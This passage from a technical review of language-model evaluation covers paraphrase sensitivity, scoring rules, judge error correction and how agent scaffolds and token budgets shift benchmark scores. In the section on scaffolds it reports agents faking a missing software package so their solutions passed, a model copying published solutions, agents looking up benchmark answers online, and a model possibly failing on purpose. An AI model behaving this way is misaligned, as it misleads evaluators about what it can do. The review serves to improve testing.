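Rewording doesn't affect Model A, so all its figures are 0.60. Model B fails five times in a row with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, and succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Model B is therefore better for a programmer who can test each answer automatically and try again, while Model A is better for a company that sends answers straight to customers. By the same arithmetic, a model that refuses a dangerous request in 90% of wordings will refuse five randomly chosen wordings in a row only 59% of the time.

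Model A's reliability curve is flat at 0.6. Model B's is 1 up to τ = 0.6 and then drops to 0, so the two curves cross once. Faghih and colleagues prove that such a crossing settles the comparison for every k:

Suppose two models have the same mean accessibility and their reliability curves cross once. For every k, the model whose curve is lower before the crossing and higher after it has a Reliable@k at least as high as the other's and an Access@k no higher.

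At a fixed mean, the first model's accessibilities are more spread out towards 0 and 1. Spreading out the values raises the average of A^k, because that function curves upwards, and lowers the average of 1 − (1 − A)^k, because that function curves downwards. To prove this, let H(t) be the area under the first model's curve to the right of t, minus the same area for the other model. H is zero at t = 0 and t = 1 and never negative in between. The difference in Reliable@k is the integral of k(k − 1)t^(k−2)H(t) from 0 to 1, which can't be negative. For Access@k, the multiplier of H(t) is −k(k − 1)(1 − t)^(k−2), so the difference can't be positive.

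Romanou and colleagues split the variance of marks in similar data into variance between items and variance between versions of the same item. If A is an item's accessibility, the first is the variance of A and the second is the average of A(1 − A). All of Model A's variance is between items, and all of Model B's is between versions. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, variance between versions made up about half the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. They ran each prompt once, so these shares also include any randomness in the models' replies.

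Plugging the estimated accessibility into the formula for Reliable@k gives a figure that is too high. If a model succeeds on six of seven wordings, the formula gives (6/7)⁵ = 0.46 for k = 5, because it allows the same wording to come up twice. Of the 21 ways to choose five different wordings from the seven, six leave out the wording that failed, which gives 6/21 = 0.29. Faghih and colleagues use this second method, which is unbiased.

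### What the profiles showed

Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. The main comparison had 18 to 21 models per benchmark, all answering without extended reasoning. These are the medians across models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Reliable | Latent | Brittle |
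|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |

The brittle share on SimpleQA is low only because most models could answer almost none of the questions. On GSM8K, a typical model scored 93.8% but solved every wording of only 77.8% of the items. The result on an item's original wording can also differ from the result on most of its other wordings, as it did for 15.3% of items on TruthfulQA.

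Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 62 of the 118 pairs (53%) whose mean accessibility differed by at most 2 points. This is not very surprising, because Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean, so if two models have exactly the same mean, whichever is ahead on one must be behind on the other. Most of the reversals were small, but in 11 pairs both gaps exceeded 2 points, and in eight of those both were statistically significant. The largest reversal was between LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B on MMLU. Their means were within 0.1 points, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. Across all the models, mean accessibility gave almost the same ranking as ordinary accuracy.

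The study also compared rewording a question with repeating it. Four models answered seven wordings of each item five times, on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to one wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of SimpleQA right. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of repeating one wording, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A tester who only repeats the same prompt will therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how reliable it is.

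Some of the brittleness comes from the computing systems that run the models, which don't behave identically each time. When the researchers reran GSM8K on four models with random sampling switched off, 1.2% to 2.3% of the paraphrases still got a different result. This changed the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of items.

Turning on extended reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3 raised the average reliable share from 70.5% to 78.3% on GSM8K but lowered it from 51.6% to 40.6% on MMLU. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3 points, although 32% of the items became less accessible and 25% became more accessible.

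### The choices that remain

All these figures depend on how each paper decides that two prompts have the same meaning. Faghih and colleagues ask whether the two versions are interchangeable. Thakur and colleagues ask whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer. Romanou and colleagues ask whether the right answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to find it, a rule that allows typos and missing small words. Each rule suits a different claim, and the test prompts should include typos only if the claim covers careless typing.

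A looser rule about which changes are allowed can make a model look much worse. In the tests by Thakur and colleagues, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems but answered only 38.2% of them correctly in every variant, far below the 77.8% for the median model in the accessibility study. The two studies tested mostly different models, and Thakur and colleagues used more variants per problem, but they also allowed bigger changes, such as retelling a problem for a chef or a detective, rewriting it in the style of a program, or breaking it into a series of smaller questions.

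Breaking up the problem did the most damage, making 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong. Thakur and colleagues print an abridged example in which the original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. The rewritten version asks for the third book's thickness and the total, but the part shown contains no measurements. Phi-4 replied that there wasn't enough information. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right and the check on meaning failed.

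Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked their variants or marks, but they repeated the study with different models writing the variants, checking them and marking the answers. The share of problems on which a right answer turned wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, but the order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed. Their comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

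Another weakness is that one language model usually writes all the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did little harm to most models' performance. They suggest that the models may be robust to paraphrase, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. In the accessibility study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the variants and was also one of the models tested. Thakur and colleagues found that changing only which language model did the writing moved their right-to-wrong rate by just 1.7 points. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but real users may write quite differently from any of these models.

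The tester also has to decide how much weight to give each wording. Faghih and colleagues weight all wordings equally, but suggest a possible extension that weights each one by how often people use it. Such weights can change the mean a lot, as in the earlier example of three protocols.

The reliable and latent shares are worst and best cases, so they depend on how many wordings the tester tries but not on the weights, as long as every wording has some weight. Two reliable shares are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of wordings, or at least from the same number of similar ones.

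Access@k also assumes that each attempt is an independent random draw from the set. A user who rephrases a question will probably keep some of their habits, so the second attempt is likely to help less than the formula predicts.

### Estimating performance over many prompts

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running them all under 100 prompt templates would take 1.4 million replies. PromptEval, the method from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, collects a small share of these replies and predicts the rest. In its simplest version, the probability that prompt i gets question j right is

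P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

where θ_i is how well the prompt works and β_j is how hard the question is. This is the Rasch model from school testing, with prompts in place of pupils. If a prompt got half its questions right but happened to be tried on hard ones, the model predicts that it would do better on the rest. The program balances the sample so that every prompt and every question gets a similar number of tries. It then combines the real marks with the predicted ones to estimate each prompt's score.

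PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of MMLU scores over 100 prompt templates, using only as many replies as two ordinary runs would produce. A more advanced version also uses features of the prompt's text, such as its punctuation. The method needs more replies to estimate the best and worst few percent of scores than to estimate the middle of the distribution. It works from a given pool of prompts, so it doesn't help evaluators choose the wordings.

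*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a simpler model that ignores differences in difficulty between questions. It assumes that prompts' success rates follow a Beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) or a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. With only 300 replies per MMLU test, its estimate of the distribution of prompt scores was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for the Rasch-style estimate. However, the version of PromptEval that uses prompt features was more accurate on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and on MMLU when more replies were available.

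The same statistical model can estimate the chance of succeeding many times in a row from only a few trials, which direct estimates do badly. If an AI model solves a task 80% of the time, it will pass five trials out of five about a third of the time, and a direct estimate then predicts that it will pass 60 out of 60. The true chance is about one in 650,000. Tironi and colleagues fit one distribution to all the tasks together, which lowers the estimate for a task passed five times out of five when other tasks often fail. On 3,600 graduate-level questions with five trials each, this reduced the average error at 60 attempts from 13.7 points to 1.4. They recommend the direct, unbiased estimate whenever there are at least as many trials as attempts in the claim.

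The method was tested on repeated samples of the same prompt, not on rewordings. Reliable@k has the same mathematical form, so it should carry over to rewordings if the wordings are a random sample, but it doesn't justify extending a claim to kinds of wording that the sample left out.

When the number of model calls is limited, evaluators can also test fewer items with more wordings of each. Faghih and colleagues simulated running two random wordings on half the items, which takes as many calls as running one wording on every item. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 items, the estimates of mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 were within 5 points of the full-data values in at least 95% of simulations for every model. With three wordings on a third of the items, Reliable@3 on MMLU met that standard for only 30% of models. Two wordings are therefore enough for a rough comparison,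 but not to show that a model succeeds however a request is worded.

Some testers only want to find the best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top prompt often changed when the test conditions did, especially on small budgets. It suggests ranking prompts by the lower end of the uncertainty range around their scores, so that a prompt doesn't rank first because of chance high scores on a few items. PromptEval also assumes that the tester fixed the pool of prompts in advance, but many testers now use programs that write new prompts based on how earlier ones scored. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for that case. The method starts once the program has settled on a shortlist, and it adjusts both the reported score and its margin of error to account for the final selection.

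## Answer formats and scoring rules

Two testers who average over the same wordings can still get different scores if they ask for the answer in different forms or score the replies by different rules. Of the six common ways to obtain and score an answer, two use the probabilities a model assigns to possible replies and four use the reply it writes.

### Scores from probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any text that could follow a question. A tester can therefore score a multiple-choice question without letting the model write anything, by computing the probability of each option's text:

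choice = the option a with the highest log P(a | q)

where q is the question. Longer options tend to have lower probabilities simply because they contain more words, so testers often divide the log-probability by the option's length.

This scoring method takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it assumes that the benchmark's wording of each answer is equally familiar to every model. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) by training small models on the same material in different words. They had a language model translate an English corpus into Spanish and back, then trained one model on the original and another on the round-trip version. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first model scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage,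 they scored 44.5% and 40.1%.

Their remedy, ParaEval, gives every option up to six wordings and scores it by the most probable one. The gap shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and on HellaSwag it became a 1.3-point lead for the second model. This is good evidence that the usual score partly rewards familiar phrasing, although the two translations may also have garbled some facts.

Another of their results is less convincing. Rewording only the right answer, and keeping its most probable version, raised accuracy on ARC by 8 to 14 points, which they take as a sign of hidden knowledge. But this gives the right answer six chances to score highest and each wrong answer only one, so if the scores were pure noise, the right answer would score highest six times in nine instead of one time in four. When every option had several wordings, the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell slightly,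 from 72.3% to 70.5%.

The second method puts letters in front of the options and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. It assumes the model would begin with its choice. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token choices with written answers for six models. For Llama-2 7B, the two disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. For the larger Mixtral, they disagreed on 9.0%, and the accuracies were within half a percentage point. On a set of opinion questions, adding an example with the answer "C" to the prompt made Llama-2 70B's first-token choice C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. Llama-2 7B's written answers also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, which the first-token score did not reveal.

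These models are old, but the causes are general. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) describe two in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. The model may start with a word like "I" instead of an answer letter, or it may output "A" as the first word of a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C". They supplied the opening words of the reply, ending in "my answer is:", so that an answer letter would come next. This raised Gemma-2 9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 72.1%. A plain instruction had already raised it to 70.2%, so most of the loss came from a prompt that didn't make the required format clear.

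Probabilities can also misrepresent behaviour when the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "they" 0.4 when writing about a woman who uses "she". A test based only on the most probable word detects no misgendering, but 40% of the replies will use the wrong pronoun. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) analyses this case formally and relates the minimum disagreement between the two kinds of test to how dominant the most probable word is.

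Outside testers often can't use either method. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could not get these probabilities for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash or the reasoning models it tested. Also, when a model reasons before it answers, its first token doesn't show which option it chose.

### Scores from the written reply

If the model writes its answer to a multiple-choice question, a program or another model has to work out which option it chose. Wang and colleagues checked several ways of doing this against human labels. Simple text matching identified the choice in 55% of replies, a small model shown four examples did so in 72%, and the same model trained on 1,000 labelled replies did so in 99%. Janeiro and colleagues report that *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that first-token scores, option probabilities and text matching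 could differ by more than ten points on one benchmark. Extraction errors also favour models that end with a bare letter over wordier ones.

For open-ended questions, the simplest rule is exact match, which accepts a reply only if it is on a list of correct answers. If the list is incomplete, a correct reply can be marked wrong, such as "USA" when the list contains only "United States". Matching works much better where a program can check whether two answers are equivalent. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions before comparing them. Its scores ranked models as consistently across prompts as a model judge's scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 for both.

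### What the options give away

Showing a model the options changes the task as well as the marking. A model asked to solve x³ + x = 130 has to find the answer, but if the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6, it can try each one. It may also recognise a name it couldn't recall, or rule out two of four options and have a 50% chance of guessing correctly. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that models often pick the right option while also treating others as correct to some extent.

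Sometimes the options give the answer away without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, it scored 41%, about four times the rate for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may be easy to tell from the right ones. These scores measure how much the options reveal to a model trained to exploit them. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

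Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the two formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. If a model answers a share F of questions correctly in free text and guesses the rest when it sees k options, it should score F + (1 − F)/k. Their measure of exploitation is whatever the model scores above that:

E = M − F − (1 − F)/k

where M is the multiple-choice score. With F = 60% and four options, a model should score 70%, so if it scores 90%, E is 20 points.

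Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. In only about 23% of the cases that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without, the model had worked out its own answer and chosen the nearest option. The measured gap is probably too large, because the free-text answers were marked by strict rules that can miss correct answers. On safety benchmarks, Gringras found format gaps of about 5 to 20 points on matched questions, but also used different scorers for the two formats.

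Raman and colleagues also had models reason about the question before seeing the options. Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-text performance as long as the model had to choose without reasoning again. Adding more wrong options, or harder ones, did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options.

The right answer format depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A system that sorts customer complaints into fixed categories chooses from a list, so a free-text test would give misleading results. But most people who use a chatbot don't supply the possible answers. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of user queries in which only 7.2% resembled multiple-choice questions. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue for more tests in which models construct and explain their answers.

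### Matching replies to a reference answer

Chandak and colleagues propose a method called answer matching, which keeps the questions from multiple-choice benchmarks but removes the options. The model being tested writes a free-text answer. A second model is given the question, the answer and the correct option, and judges whether the answer and the correct option mean the same thing. The second model has to recognise paraphrases, which doesn't require knowledge of the subject.

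They first tried it on hard mathematics problems, where a program could determine whether each free-text answer was right. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Probability of each option, with only the question shown | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
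| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the correct answer | 0.98 |

A tiny model that had the correct answer did much better than a model hundreds of times its size that didn't. In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice verdict was wrong, the tested model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer on its own.

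For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are often in words, people used web searches and calculators to mark replies from four models. Recent models that compare replies with a reference answer agreed with these graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The graders used the same reference answers, so a wrong one would have misled both them and the models. The low agreement for multiple choice doesn't make it a bad test of choosing between options.

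Removing the answer options changed the ranking of models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while some open models that did well on multiple choice fell. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model scored about 60%. The total cost was no higher than for multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options.

Answer matching needs questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without the answer options, unlike "Which of the following is a mammal?" Dropping unsuitable questions removed more than half the dataset and left a larger share of science and mathematics, so formats have to be compared on the same remaining questions. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving several answers at once. The method also doesn't suit translations, summaries or computer programs, which can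 be good in many ways.

### Whether the model or the scorer is sensitive

Rigid scoring can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is, which is why Hua and colleagues call prompt sensitivity largely an artefact. When they used a model judge, both average scores and model rankings varied less across prompts. Across 12 prompts on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, the average correlation between rankings of four open models was 0.30 with option probabilities and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Janeiro and colleagues' evidence about the wording of answers supports the same view.

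Faghih and colleagues held the scorer fixed and still found that wording affected correctness. With random sampling switched off, repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. These results are largely compatible with Hua and colleagues' argument because they concern individual questions, while that argument relies mainly on averages and rankings.

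A fixed scorer can still make mistakes. If a judge gives the wrong mark to 2% of replies at random, two correct replies will get different marks 3.9% of the time (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), which is far too little to explain a difference of 16.4%. But over 12 wordings, a model that always answers correctly will get at least one wrong mark on 22% of questions (1 − 0.98¹²). That is not far below the 27% of questions on which Hua and colleagues' human graders saw correctness change. The graders settled disagreements by majority vote, so their error rate was probably well below 2%, but any count of questions whose marks changed at least once needs this check. Errors that depend on the wording are harder to rule out. If a casual question gets a casual answer that the scorer can't parse, the scorer's error will make the model look unreliable.

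A tester could separate the two explanations by running each wording several times, saving the replies, and having people mark a random sample without seeing which wording produced each one. If the differences between wordings disappear when people do the marking, the automatic scorer caused them. If replies to different wordings still disagree more often than replies to the same wording, the model is sensitive to wording. Hua and colleagues used human marks but ran each wording only once, while Faghih and colleagues repeated their runs but used automatic scorers.

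### All-or-nothing marks

Even error-free scoring can give a misleading picture of progress. In the early 2020s, researchers reported "emergent abilities", which seemed absent in smaller language models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

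Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives a mark only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

Accuracy per digit rises by ten points each time, but the score stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.6% will more likely than not get zero on 100 problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the improvement across GPT-3 models looked much smoother.

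This doesn't prove that every sudden improvement is an artefact, and real errors are rarely independent. Exact match is also the right metric for someone who needs the whole number to be correct, as with a bank account. But a tester who wants to know whether an ability is developing should also report partial credit.

### Judges with a rubric, and how to correct their errors

Essays and medical advice often have no single reference answer, so testers give a model judge a rubric, or list of criteria. This assumes that the criteria cover what matters and that the judge applies them correctly. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, checked the second assumption by constructing short science answers that each contained a known selection of ten claims and having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which claims were present.

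The judge was wrong on only 4.7% of the claims, almost always because it accepted a claim that was absent. It accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. With a pass mark of six claims out of ten, these errors made 10% of its pass-or-fail decisions wrong. Just five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. These rates come from one judge and 13 questions, so they won't carry over to other tests.

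Testers need marks they know to be right (gold labels) to measure how often a judge errs. Zhu also computed a standard measure of internal consistency, which doesn't require gold labels. It was 0.52 for both the judge's marks and the error-free marks, so it gave no indication of the judge's mistakes.

With gold labels for a sample of replies, a tester can correct the overall rate. Suppose the judge is looking for unsafe replies. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe replies that it leaves alone. If the true rate of unsafe replies is t, the observed rate is

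observed = t × Se + (1 − t) × (1 − Sp)

The first term counts the unsafe replies that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for t gives

t = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the judge flags 30% of replies and has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, then

t = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%

Out of 1,000 replies, 250 are unsafe and the judge flags 225 of them. It also flags 75 of the 750 safe ones, for a total of 300.

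False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If only 1% of replies are unsafe, the same judge flags 10.8%, and 92% of those flags are wrong. The corrected rate is still right on average, but a small error in the estimated specificity can be larger than the unsafe rate itself. Even in the first example, a specificity of 90% estimated from 100 safe replies has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, which alone puts the corrected rate anywhere from about 19% to 30%.

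The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between models but the tester uses the same rates for all of them. Suppose two models both give unsafe replies 25% of the time, but the second discusses dangers at length before refusing, and the judge mistakes more of its safe replies for unsafe ones. If the judge's specificity is 90% for the first model and 80% for the second, it flags 30% and 37.5% of their replies. Correcting both with a specificity of 90% gives 25% and 34%, a 9-point difference between two equally safe models.

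The same problem arises between formats, because a program that reads a single letter makes different mistakes from a judge that reads a paragraph. Testers therefore need a random sample of gold labels for each combination of model and format they compare. Each sample needs to cover many questions, because a judge's errors can cluster on a few.

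## Scaffolds, tools and effort in capability tests

Many capability tests now set tasks that take hundreds of steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The model works as an agent, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next. The scaffold runs this loop, and almost every part of the scaffold can change the score.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the agent has to fix a bug so that a set of hidden tests passes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists the steps that the scaffold controls, from building the prompt to stopping. With marking added, a run looks like this:

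1. The scaffold combines the task, its own instructions and a list of tools into a prompt. These instructions can conflict. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a benchmark that told agents to return a blank if they couldn't find an answer, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and set a flag to "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their accuracy.
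2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, usually through a company that hosts it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosts of open models that cut replies short or returned errors, which lowered the models' scores.
3. The scaffold finds the tool request in the reply and runs it. One coding scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, which makes it awkward to run a slow set of tests. Two others, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.
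4. The scaffold adds the result to the history and shortens the history if it gets too long. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had the model summarise earlier steps once the history passed 130,000 tokens. If the summary leaves out a failed fix, the agent may try it again.
5. The scaffold decides whether to continue. It may stop when the agent submits an answer, when time or tokens run out, or when the host returns an error. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until then.
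6. The scorer runs the hidden tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, do this in a fresh copy of the software environment, because some agents had faked a missing software package in their own copy. Their solutions passed there and failed in the fresh one.

### The same model under different scaffolds

Dan and colleagues ran three open models on 642 coding tasks under the three scaffolds from step 3. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

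| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold made little difference to the scores of the two stronger models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points. This may be partly because the stronger models solve nearly every task, so a better scaffold can add little. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent.

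*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, compared developers' own coding products with general scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. Neither product was significantly better than the general scaffold. When METR resampled the results at random many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. One possible reason is that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help,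 although there was no user to reply.

Other comparisons show much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifted scores on an older coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A more elaborate scaffold isn't necessarily better, though. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) cites results on that older benchmark in which Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with a far richer one.

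In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 questions that require web research and reading files, with three attempts at each. Starace compared the ReAct scaffold with two that plan first, one of which also reviews progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planning and review. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

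The 28-point gap for Opus probably overestimates what planning adds. It excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in fetching web pages through Anthropic's service, which may have removed some of the harder attempts. The gap falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds. Those two had nearly the same estimated effect on Opus, multiplying its odds of success by about 3.3 and 3.6 relative to ReAct, so the tools may explain much of the difference.

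Kapoor and colleagues found that which scaffold works better can depend on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which controls the browser through software, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark also tended to do better than a general one, as they did in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software.

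These results suggest that what an agent can see and do matters more than how the scaffold arranges its planning. Inkling doesn't fit this pattern well, because its best and worst scores came from the two scaffolds with similar tools.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

Elicitation means trying to get a system's best performance through better prompts, tools, scaffolds or larger budgets. A success shows that the model can do the task with the help it had, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. In the earlier notation, best(m, h) is model m's highest success rate with at most h units of help. Apart from random error, any score from a protocol within that limit is a lower bound on best(m, h).

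A success proves the capability only if the agent did the task itself. Dan and colleagues describe a model that appeared to solve 351 tasks but had copied published solutions from a website. When they blocked the site, only 237 of those successes remained. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also discarded a customer-service scaffold because its worked examples included items from the test.

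Feedback can also help an agent. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit many answers to each question and counted the question as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, the extra submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when it didn't. The higher figure is relevant to software, where the agent can run tests, but not to a user who asks a hard question and can't check the answer.

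A few failures are weak evidence of what a model can do, even under the protocol tested. A model that solves a task in 45% of attempts will fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). More attempts reduce that uncertainty, but they don't show what the model would do with a better tool or ten times the budget. They also don't help if the model is failing on purpose.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says in a call for research proposals that evaluations should aim for reliable upper bounds on what agents can do within the available budget. Because failures can't prove such a bound, a tester can only argue for one, by showing that several different kinds of extra help no longer improve the agent's performance.

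### Plotting score against effort

The simplest kind of help to vary is the budget. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave each agent a large token budget and recorded when it first reached its best answer. On tasks marked right or wrong, this gives a curve:

S(t) = the share of attempts that had produced a correct answer by the time they had used t tokens

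One long run therefore gives the score at every smaller budget. To check whether the curve has levelled off, they compare the score at the budget limit, or cap, with the score at half of it:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here g is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as a plateau. For example, if a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million, g is 2/0.301, or about 6.6, so the curve is still rising. If the score at 10 million were 60.2%, g would be about 0.7, which counts as a plateau.

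They tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level in common use. The last column converts that gain into points per tenfold increase:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
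| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget rose by just 37%. All six models were still improving at the limit, so their scores are lower bounds. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points.

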